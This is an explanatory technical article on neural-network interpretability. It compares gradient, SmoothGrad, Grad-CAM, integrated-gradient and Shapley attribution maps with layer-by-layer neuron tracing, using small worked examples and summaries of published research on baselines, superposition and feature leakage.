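# Saliency and attribution maps compared with tracing neurons through layers: what each can and cannot show

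## The questions that maps and layer tracing answer

A saliency map gives each part of one input to a neural network, usually each pixel of an image or each word of a text, a score for its effect on a chosen output. These scores are called attributions, so the map is also commonly called an attribution map. In layer tracing, researchers follow the network's weights, or the activity of its neurons, from one layer to the next to find out what a hidden neuron responds to and how it affects the neurons after it.

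People easily confuse the two kinds of result because both are often shown as pictures. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that an attribution method can identify the inputs behind a prediction without showing what the network does with them. A heatmap that highlights a dog's face gives information about that region of that photograph, but doesn't show whether the network has a neuron for dog faces or would still answer "dog" if that neuron were removed.

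### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output using many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of an earlier layer as its inputs. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations change from one input to the next.

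A very small example, network A, has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The weights of h1 are 1 and −1, and its bias is zero. When x1 is larger, h1 equals x1 − x2 and h2 is zero. When x2 is larger, h2 equals x2 − x1 and h1 is zero. In both cases, y is the absolute difference |x1 − x2|.

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. Whether we use the logit or the probability affects an explanation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images that maximise the logit of a class. They didn't use the probability because it also rises when the scores of the other classes fall.

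The gradient of an output is the list of its derivatives with respect to the input values, taken at one input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when its input value alone changes very slightly. For network A at the input (3, 1), the gradient is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2.

Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small window of the previous layer, perhaps 5 by 5 positions, and the layer applies the same set of weights at every position. The activations that one set of weights produces across the whole image form a grid called a channel, and a layer has many channels. Researchers often say "neuron" when they mean a whole channel.

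The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, needs a few more terms. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. From there on every token position has a running total, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Two kinds of layer read from this total and add to it:

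- Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads working in parallel, and a head reads from the residual stream of some tokens and writes to that of another.
- MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each position separately. In the original design such a layer computes W2·ReLU(W1·h + b1) + b2, where h is the residual stream at that position, W1 and W2 are weight matrices and b1 and b2 are biases. The units inside the ReLU are what people mean by the neurons of a transformer, and there are typically about four times as many of them in one layer as there are numbers in the residual stream.

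A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the residual stream into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Because each layer writes to the stream by addition, a researcher can split the final total into what each layer added (up to a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which is close to linear for a fixed input). This gives only the direct effects. An early layer also changes what later layers read, and those are nonlinear.

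### Two networks with the same output

Network B has the same layout as A but different numbers:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 + 10)
y = 2·h1 + h2 − 10

To see what it computes, write d for x1 − x2. If d lies between 0 and 10, then h1 = d and h2 = 10 − d, so y = 2d + 10 − d − 10 = d. If d is negative, then h1 = 0 and h2 = 10 − d, so y = −d. In both cases y = |x1 − x2|, exactly as in network A. At the input (3, 1) the insides of the two networks look like this:

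| Input (3, 1) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum entering h1 | 2 | 2 |
| Activation of h1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum entering h2 | −2 | 8 |
| Activation of h2 | 0 | 8 |
| Output y | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2·2 + 8 − 10 = 2 |

The networks stop agreeing when d exceeds 10. Above that value, h2 in network B is zero and y becomes 2d − 10, so the input (12, 0) gives 12 in network A and 14 in network B. A tester who never tried a difference above 10 could not tell the networks apart from their outputs. Barez and colleagues raise the same possibility for large models, two of which can match in input–output behaviour while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

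### Four questions

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an input mattered. At (3, 1), a method that depends only on how y varies with x1 and x2 must give the same result for both networks, as long as it stays in the range where they agree. Their gradients are equal there. In network B, h1 contributes 2 to the derivative with respect to x1 and h2 contributes −1, for a total of 1, the same as in network A.

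*What does this neuron respond to in general?* The answer covers many inputs and doesn't have to mention the output. In network A, the neuron h2 is active when x2 exceeds x1. In network B, h2 is active whenever x1 − x2 is below 10, so it is always active for inputs of moderate size.

*Through which neurons did the effect pass?* Raising x1 from 3 to 4 raises the output of both networks from 2 to 3. In network A, the whole increase comes through h1, while h2 stays at zero. In network B, h1 rises by 1 and counts double, which adds 2 to the output, while h2 drops from 8 to 7, which subtracts 1. For large networks, the answer is usually a circuit, a subset of the units and connections claimed to produce a behaviour.

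*What would change under an intervention?* An intervention sets part of the computation by hand and lets the rest run. The most common kind is ablation, which replaces an activation with zero, an average or its value on another input. Setting h2 to zero at (3, 1) leaves network A's output at 2 but changes network B's from 2 to −6.

Evidence that answers one question may not answer another, and the gap is largest between finding information in a layer and showing that the network uses it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a feature (a property such as "mentions a dog") into six levels. The lowest, encoding, requires that some decoder use the layer to predict the feature better than a guess made without the layer. The second, accessibility, requires that a stated type of decoder read the feature to a stated accuracy. The third, identification,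 requires recovering the feature's own direction among the activations. The fourth, functional substitution, requires that the rest of the model behave as before when a reconstruction replaces the original activations. The fifth requires that an intervention on the feature change behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires that the explanation predict the results of interventions that were not used to fit it. Shi and colleagues do not treat each level as logically implying those below it, so evidence for a high level does not automatically establish the others.

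Attribution can enter this scheme at more than one place. Barez and colleagues note that a map can locate the important pixels, and ablating those pixels can then test whether they affect the model's output. The same calculations work on hidden neurons instead of pixels, and attribution then becomes similar to tracing.

### One input or all inputs

A local description holds for one input, and perhaps for others close to it, while a global description holds for every input. For network A, "y equals x1 − x2" is a correct local description at (3, 1) and wherever x1 is at least as large as x2. It is wrong at (1, 3), where the gradient is (−1, 1) instead of (1, −1). The global description is "y equals |x1 − x2|". A reader who saw only the gradient at (3, 1) might well conclude that increasing x2 always lowers the output.

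Saliency maps are local, meaning that each one applies to a single input. Weights are global because they stay the same for every input, though a weight's effect on a particular input depends on which neurons are active. Tracing can be local or global. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a single query from circuits meant to account for a capability over a whole dataset of queries. Even a dataset is only a sample of the possible inputs. Simonyan and colleagues produced both a local picture, the saliency map for a particular photograph, and a global one, a synthetic image that represents a class and isn't tied to any photograph.

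It is easy to get a global picture of a first-layer neuron, one that applies to all inputs. Suppose the inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels and the neuron connects to every pixel. It has 784 weights, one per pixel, and we can display them in a 28 by 28 grid with positive weights light and negative ones dark. These weights are proportional to the input that makes the neuron's sum largest among all inputs of the same overall magnitude (Euclidean norm).

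This stops working in the second layer, where a neuron has one weight for each first-layer neuron, and those neurons have no natural places in a grid of pixels. A weight of 0.7 on neuron 112 is uninformative until somebody knows what neuron 112 responds to. The ReLU between the layers adds a second difficulty because it switches first-layer neurons on and off depending on the input, so pixels affect the second layer through different first-layer neurons for different inputs. Convolutional layers keep some spatial layout. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the weights between two channels as a 5 by 5 grid, in which a positive entry means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position. But these weights apply to the earlier neuron's activity, so interpreting the grid still requires knowing what that neuron responds to.

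### Neurons that respond to several things

A single neuron is hard to explain when it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images that excite it contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which rules out the explanation that it responds to some subtle property cats and cars share. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to explain, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations. A saliency map for a class score avoids this problem because computing it doesn't require naming the hidden neurons.

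One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. This seems to happen in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a middle layer that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They explain this as a way to save a neuron, since later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

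Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible version. Two features, f1 and f2, are each present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0), independently of each other. The layer can hold only one number, and stores h = f1 − f2. A decoder that reads f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h) is wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², because h is then 0 and both look absent. The decoder therefore explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder explains at most half of the variance, however rare the features are. The hidden neurons of network A apply the same two ReLUs to x1 − x2. They return (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, but turn (3, 1) into (2, 0).

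A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If two features occupy one neuron each and the pair of axes is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and rotating back gives each feature its own neuron again. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which a single decoder can still read the features to a stated accuracy. In large language models superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

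### Early pictures of hidden neurons

Researchers wanted to see past the first layer before saliency maps took their current form. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (2008), Lee, Ekanadham and Ng trained two layers on unlabeled 14 by 14 patches of natural photographs to compare the second layer with an area of the visual cortex. They visualized each second-layer neuron as a sum of the first-layer pictures, weighted by its connections. Lee, Grosse and colleagues extended the approach to a third layer and full-sized images in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009).

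*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) compares this weighted sum with two other ways of picturing a hidden neuron. One draws samples from a generative network while keeping the chosen neuron switched on. The other, activation maximisation, starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them along the gradient of the neuron's activation, keeping the overall magnitude of the image fixed.

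Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximisation to a convolutional classifier with 1,000 classes, where the neuron they maximised was the score of a known class. They also computed the gradient of that score at a real photograph, without changing the photograph. The saliency map showed the size of the derivative at each pixel, and computing it took one backward pass through the network. They credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with using a similar technique earlier for Bayesian classifiers.

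## Computing a gradient map and choosing a baseline

To make a gradient map, a researcher picks one output of the network, computes its derivative with respect to every input value, and combines the derivatives into one score per pixel or token. Some methods also compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that usually represents having nothing to detect. The output, the method of combining derivatives, and the baseline can each change the heatmap, but the heatmap doesn't show which ones the researcher chose.

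### From an output to a heatmap

For a classifier, the usual candidates for the output are the logit of a class, the difference between two logits, and the probability of a class. A map of the "dog" logit shows what raises that score, including anything that raises the scores of all classes together. In a map of the "dog" logit minus the "wolf" logit, whatever raises both equally cancels out. The probability compares the class with all the others at once. If z_j is the logit of class j, p_j is its probability, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the input, then

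∇p_i = p_i · Σ_j p_j · (∇z_i − ∇z_j)

With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the probability hardly responds to small changes in the input when p is near 0 or 1. But the factor is the same for every pixel, so after rescaling the colours, a heatmap of the probability gradient looks the same as one of the logit-difference gradient.

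Backpropagation computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. In network A at (3, 1), y changes one for one with each hidden neuron. The sum entering h1 is positive, so its ReLU passes the derivative on unchanged, and multiplying by the weights 1 and −1 gives 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. The sum entering h2 is negative, so a slight change in the inputs leaves h2 at zero, and h2 adds nothing to either derivative. As *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, gradient methods require access to the network's parameters and work only on differentiable models.

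The last step is to combine the derivatives into one score per pixel or token. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value. They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. A token has hundreds or thousands of derivatives, one for each number in its embedding. One common token score is the length (Euclidean norm) of the gradient vector, which is never negative. Another multiplies each derivative by the matching embedding value and adds up the products. For a token with embedding (1, 1) and gradient (1, −1), the first score is about 1.41 and the second is 0, so the choice of score alone can make the same token look important or irrelevant.

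### Four scores and their meaning

The input gradient is a rate of change, in units of output per unit of input. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large derivative as a sign that a small change to that pixel would affect the class score a lot. The derivatives are not shares of the output, since at (3, 1) they add up to 0 while the output is 2. They also depend on the units of the input. If x1 were in centimetres instead of metres, its derivative would be a hundred times smaller.

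Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input, which removes the dependence on units. In a linear model, y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the result is the term each input adds to the output. For the running example it is (3, −1), which adds up to the output of 2. The sum always equals the output in a ReLU network without biases, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. With biases, the sum generally differs from the output. An input of zero scores zero however steeply the output depends on it, so a black pixel stored as zero cannot stand out.

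*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) describes SmoothGrad as an average of the input gradients at copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. Each number is an average rate of change near the input, and the amount of noise sets how wide an area the average covers. At (3, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 1 on both inputs makes x2 larger than x1 in about 8% of the copies. The gradient at those copies is (−1, 1), so the average over all copies is about (0.84, −0.84). SmoothGrad maps usually look cleaner than plain gradient maps, but Shah and colleagues caution that the plain gradient passed checks on randomised networks that several methods with better-looking maps had failed.

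Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a channel's weight as the derivative of the class score with respect to the channel's activations, averaged over all positions. The map is the weighted sum of the channels' activation grids, with negative values set to zero. Suppose the layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. Channel 1 has activation 4 at the top left and an average derivative of 0.5. Channel 2 has activation 2 in both right-hand positions and an average derivative of −1. All other activations are zero. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left, −2 in both right-hand positions and 0 at the bottom left, so only the top left remains in the map. Each cell covers a region of the image, and software enlarges the small grid to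 the image's size, so the soft outline of a Grad-CAM blob comes from the enlargement, not from the network.

### Saturation

A gradient describes the output only in the immediate vicinity of the input, which causes trouble when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

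f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the input gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen in an image classifier when an image contains ample evidence for a class, because slightly more or less evidence then barely changes the output.

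Adding noise helps only if the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input onto the sloping part. At x = 2, SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 1 gives about 0.16, because 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.25, almost no copies fall below 1, and the score is practically zero again.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved the problem by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline to the input. Let x′ be the baseline and divide the straight line from x′ to x into m equal steps. In one small step, input i changes by (x_i − x′_i)/m, and the output changes by approximately the sum, over all inputs, of the derivative times that change. The method credits each input with its own term in the sum. Adding up the terms over all steps gives

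IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

As m grows, this approaches the exact integrated gradient, which is the change in the input multiplied by the average derivative along the line. In the saturation example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5 and IG is 2 · 0.5 = 1.

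The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the sum of the IG values, which therefore equals g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property "completeness". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) emphasises that it gives the size and sign of each score a definite meaning. Adding the values across colour channels or embedding dimensions preserves completeness, but taking absolute values or the largest value destroys it.

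A user can check the calculation against the sum property. With 5 steps, the saturation example gives 0.8 instead of 1, because only two of the five points lie on the slope. With 25 steps it gives 0.96, and with 101 steps 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They recommend comparing the sum with the difference in outputs every time and adding steps if the two don't match. This check catches only numerical errors, not a bad choice of baseline, because the sum property holds for any baseline.

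IG also has implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. IG depends on the network only through the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and the chain rule gives the same derivatives whatever hidden neurons lie between. The input gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad share this property. It does not hold for layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which use their own rules to pass a score back through each layer.

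Sundararajan and colleagues list further requirements, which they call axioms. An input that the function doesn't depend on must score zero. If a function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs, so IG for a logit difference is IG for one logit minus IG for the other. They cite a 2004 theorem by Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, that the methods satisfying these axioms, implementation invariance and the sum property are those that integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable inputs with equal values, but averages over several paths can also do this. Wang and colleagues caution that satisfying the axioms may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

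IG has helped find faults in networks. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which combined the features of atoms and atom pairs incompletely. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, IG showed that the name "charles" was a cue for a yes/no question. In a network that grades eye disease, the edges of lesions in a retinal image scored positive and their interiors negative, a difference that a map of absolute values would have hidden.

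### One input, three baselines

For y = |x1 − x2| at (3, 1), the integrated gradients (IG) attribution depends on the baseline. On the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input, x1 is larger than x2 at every point after the baseline, so the gradient is (1, −1). Multiplying each component by the change in its input, 3 for x1 and 1 for x2, gives an IG attribution of (3, −1).

With (1, 1) as the baseline, only x1 changes, increasing by 2. The gradient is again (1, −1), so IG is (2, 0). The score for x2 is zero because its value is the same in the baseline and the input, even though the output is just as sensitive to x2 as to x1.

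The line from (1, 3) passes through (2, 2), where the output is zero. The gradient is (−1, 1) on the first half and (1, −1) on the second. Each input contributes −1 as the output falls from 2 to 0 and +1 as it rises back to 2, so IG is (0, 0). This is consistent with the sum property because the output is 2 at both ends.

The three results are all valid, because each compares the input with a different baseline. A user who can't settle on one baseline can average the attributions over several. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged attributions add up to the output minus the mean output of the baselines. Averaging the three results above gives (1.67, −0.33), which adds up to 1.33. This equals the output, 2, minus the mean baseline output, which is (0 + 0 + 2)/3, or 0.67.

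Network B produces the same three results because it computes the same function along these lines. No gradient or IG map of these comparisons can therefore show that h2 is inactive in network A and active in network B. For IG, the two networks have to match along the whole line from the baseline to the input, not only at the input. With the baseline (20, 0), which is outside the range where they match, the IG scores would add up to −18 for network A and −28 for network B. These totals would show that the functions differ, but not which neurons cause the difference.

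Grad-CAM is an exception because it uses hidden activations. If we treat h1 and h2 as channels with one position each, the Grad-CAM score is 1·2 + 1·0 = 2 for network A and 2·2 + 1·8 = 12 for network B. So two networks with the same outputs can have different Grad-CAM maps, and a difference between two such maps is no evidence that the networks treat the input differently.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, start from the same kind of baseline but switch inputs from their baseline value to their actual value one at a time. Each input's score is the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order. With n inputs, the formula for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *DeepLeak* (2026) is

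φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(x with S and i present) − f(x with only S present)]

where S runs over all sets of inputs that don't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and absent inputs take their baseline values.

Two inputs have only two orders. From the baseline (0, 0), switching x1 first raises the output from 0 to 3, and switching x2 then lowers it to 2, for contributions of 3 and −1. If x2 goes first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x1 then raises it to 2, for contributions of 1 each. The average is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. The scores at (3, 1), all of which are the same for networks A and B apart from a negligible difference under SmoothGrad, are:

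| Score at (3, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 1 | 0.84 | −0.84 | 0 |
| IG from (0, 0) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| IG from (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| IG from (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

IG and the Shapley values disagree from the same baseline because the Shapley calculation evaluates the function at (0, 1), where x2 is the larger input and raises the output. IG's straight path to (3, 1) never enters the region where x2 is larger. In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function is min(x1, x2), the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x1, the input that limits it, while the Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

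Applying Shapley values to deep networks raises practical problems. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be switched from baseline to real values in 10,000! orders, and even a single order requires 10,000 runs of the network. Halfway through an order, the image is a patchwork of real and baseline pixels, unlike anything in the training data. IG's straight line also passes through unusual images, such as very dark versions of the photograph, but these keep its shapes intact.

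Shapley values also depend on what "absent" means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes replacing absent inputs with one fixed baseline, averaging over many baselines, and averaging over the values the absent inputs take in the data given the present ones. Suppose that x1 is always 2 more than x2 in the data. The output is then always 2, so knowing one or both inputs doesn't change its expected value. Under the last definition, both Shapley values at (3, 1) are therefore 0, whereas the fixed baseline (0, 0) gives 2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

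### Baselines for images and text

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score of the input itself. For image classifiers, they use a black image. The baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly change a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but with that photograph as the baseline, the map for an elephant photograph would also contain traces of the microscope. An image of random noise also contains no signal, but they found that a black image may show edges more cleanly.

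A black baseline gives a score of zero to any pixel that is black in the photograph, because that pixel doesn't change along the line. In a photograph of a black cat on a white sofa, the darkest parts of the cat therefore get no attribution, and most of it can go to the sofa. A white baseline gives white pixels a score of zero instead. Sarpong and Commey list the mean of the data, an example from the training set and a blurred copy of the input as other common choices. A blurred copy has the same overall colours as the photograph but no detail, so it suits a question about texture or shape better than one about colour. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and that a study should report its baseline along with its heatmap.

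For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline. No word has an all-zero embedding, and the points between the baseline and the input don't correspond to words either. They defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so the zero vector represents a complete lack of importance. In their translation example, they zeroed the embedding of every token except the start and end markers. Because the markers were the same in the baseline and the input, their attribution scores were necessarily zero.

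Shifting or rescaling the inputs does not change IG's attributions, provided you transform the baseline in the same way and adjust the model to match. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as affine scale invariance. A baseline of zero can break it in practice. Many image classifiers take pixel values with the training-set average subtracted, so an array of zeros represents an average-coloured image instead of a black one.

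### Whether large gradients mark the important features

Two lines of research question whether even an accurate input gradient highlights the features that a classifier relies on. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that the softmax function depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient. For example, if two classes have logits z1 = x1 and z2 = x2, the gradient of z1 is (1, 0). Adding 5·x2 to both logits changes z1 to x1 + 5·x2 and its gradient to (1, 5). A map of z1 now shows x2 as stronger evidence for class 1 than x1, although raising x2 still makes class 1 less probable.

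IG on a single logit has the same weakness, because adding g to the logit adds g's IG scores to the attribution. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, since the old and new logits are different functions even though the two classifiers always agree. Using the logit difference solves this particular problem, because g cancels out.

In a second construction, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid wave, ε·sin(mx), to the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.01, while its derivative can change by 10. The wave affects IG much less. For a function of one input, IG equals the loss at the input minus the loss at the baseline, so the wave can change it by at most 0.02.

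These constructions show what is possible, but gradient maps of ordinary networks do tend to highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret looked for the reason in another reading of the logits. If exp(z_i) is treated as an unnormalised probability of finding the image x in class i, then the gradient of z_i points towards images that are more typical of that class. They proposed that gradient maps look sensible when this implied distribution resembles the real distribution of images, which is a different matter from how the network tells classes apart. (On the same reading, the gradient of a logit difference points towards images more typical of one class than the other, which is closer to what a user wants to know.)

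They tested the idea on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network that reached 78.0% accuracy. They also trained three variants, one with an added training term that pulled the implied distribution towards the real one, one with a term that pushed it away, and one with a penalty on the size of the gradient. To measure how well each implied distribution matched the data, they generated images by following the gradient of a class logit and tested whether a separately trained classifier could identify them. The classifier recognised 59% of the images from the original network, 73% from the variant pulled towards the data, 16% from the one pushed away and 80% from the one with the gradient penalty. The gradient maps improved or worsened in line with the hypothesis, both to the eye and in a test that removed the lowest-scoring pixels and measured the loss of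 accuracy.

The most telling result was that maps from the variant trained to match the data distribution and the one trained with the gradient penalty identified the original network's unimportant pixels better than its own maps did. A good score may therefore reflect what images look like as much as how the network being explained works. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The gradient penalty produced the best match to the data distribution without being designed to, so general smoothness could account for part of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners either to avoid maps of logit gradients or to use networks trained in one of these two ways.

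Srinivas and Bordt later gave a more specific explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They call a network robust "off the manifold" when it responds less to changes that make an image unnatural than to changes that turn it into another natural image. They prove that such a network's gradients lie approximately in the directions of natural variation, and find that the effect grows with this kind of robustness. Too much robustness harms accuracy, so good-looking gradients aren't generally a sign of a better classifier.

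Shah and colleagues tested more directly whether larger gradients mark more useful pixels. For every image in a dataset, they ranked the pixels by gradient size and made two copies, one with only the top k percent of the pixels and one with only the bottom k percent. They trained one new network on the top-pixel copies and another on the bottom-pixel copies, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A negative result means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

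The results varied with the data and the architecture. For small fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive throughout, but on images of clothing it was no better than for a random ranking. For ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network, it was negative on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40. It was positive for networks with adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs, and it grew with the strength of the changes the networks had learned to withstand.

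Shah and colleagues acknowledge that retraining measures which pixels help a new network, and that nobody knows for certain which ones the original used. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset with a known answer. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square pattern. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

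When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients of ordinary networks were also concentrated there. Shah and colleagues concluded that a gradient map can mark places that matter in other images of the dataset, and called this feature leakage. They also proved that it can occur in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, using a simplified dataset. Each input has d blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first d/2, chosen at random. They showed that there is a classifier with the largest possible margin, the kind of solution that training approaches, whose gradient has the same size in all of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. The gradient correctly leaves out the blocks that never carry a signal, but it does not show which block carries the signal in a given input.

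One reply is that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the input, not which parts of the input the model used. If a digit can appear in either block, the score may well be sensitive to changes in both. Multiplying by the input fixes the problem in the simplest version of the theorem's dataset, where blocks without a signal are exactly zero and so score zero under gradient times input and under IG from a zero baseline. It may not help in BlockMNIST, because the square pattern isn't blank. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) reports leakage measured with IG, which was chosen to rule out saturation as the cause. Leakage persisted in networks with smooth activation functions and a penalty on curvature, which suggests that sharp bends in the output are not the cause either. The findings of Shah and colleagues therefore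 count against reading any single gradient map of an ordinary classifier as a list of the features it used, but not necessarily against reading maps of adversarially trained networks that way.

### Language models

Researchers use these methods on short text classification tasks much as they do on images. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared IG, SHAP and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, on a small transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. IG consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful", SHAP scores varied with the settings, and attention rollout often favoured punctuation and special tokens. These results are weak evidence about the network because the comparison was qualitative and relied partly on human intuition about which words should matter.

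Generated text poses another problem because it has no single output. Walker and Ewetz (2025) note in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that choosing the next token is a classification over the vocabulary, so any attribution method for classifiers can explain one token. To explain a longer passage, researchers commonly compute attribution scores for each token in it, then add up only the scores given to prompt tokens. This leaves out any influence that passes through text the model has already generated, such as intermediate steps of a calculation.

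Walker and Ewetz keep those scores and pass them back to the prompt. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1. Suppose a prompt consists of tokens a and b, and the model generates u and then v. Token u gets 0.9 of its influence from a and 0.1 from b, while v gets 0.1 from a, 0.2 from b and 0.7 from u. The direct influence of b on v is twice that of a. When the route through u is included, the influence of a on v is 0.1 + 0.7·0.9 = 0.73 and that of b is 0.2 + 0.7·0.1 = 0.27.

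In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40% over the usual sum. They call their structure an attribution graph. Its nodes are tokens, whereas other researchers use the name for a graph of a model's hidden units. They present it as a simplified description of how influence spreads, not as an account of the internal computation. Dropping negative scores would turn IG's (3, −1) in the running example into (3, 0), hiding that x2 lowers the output.

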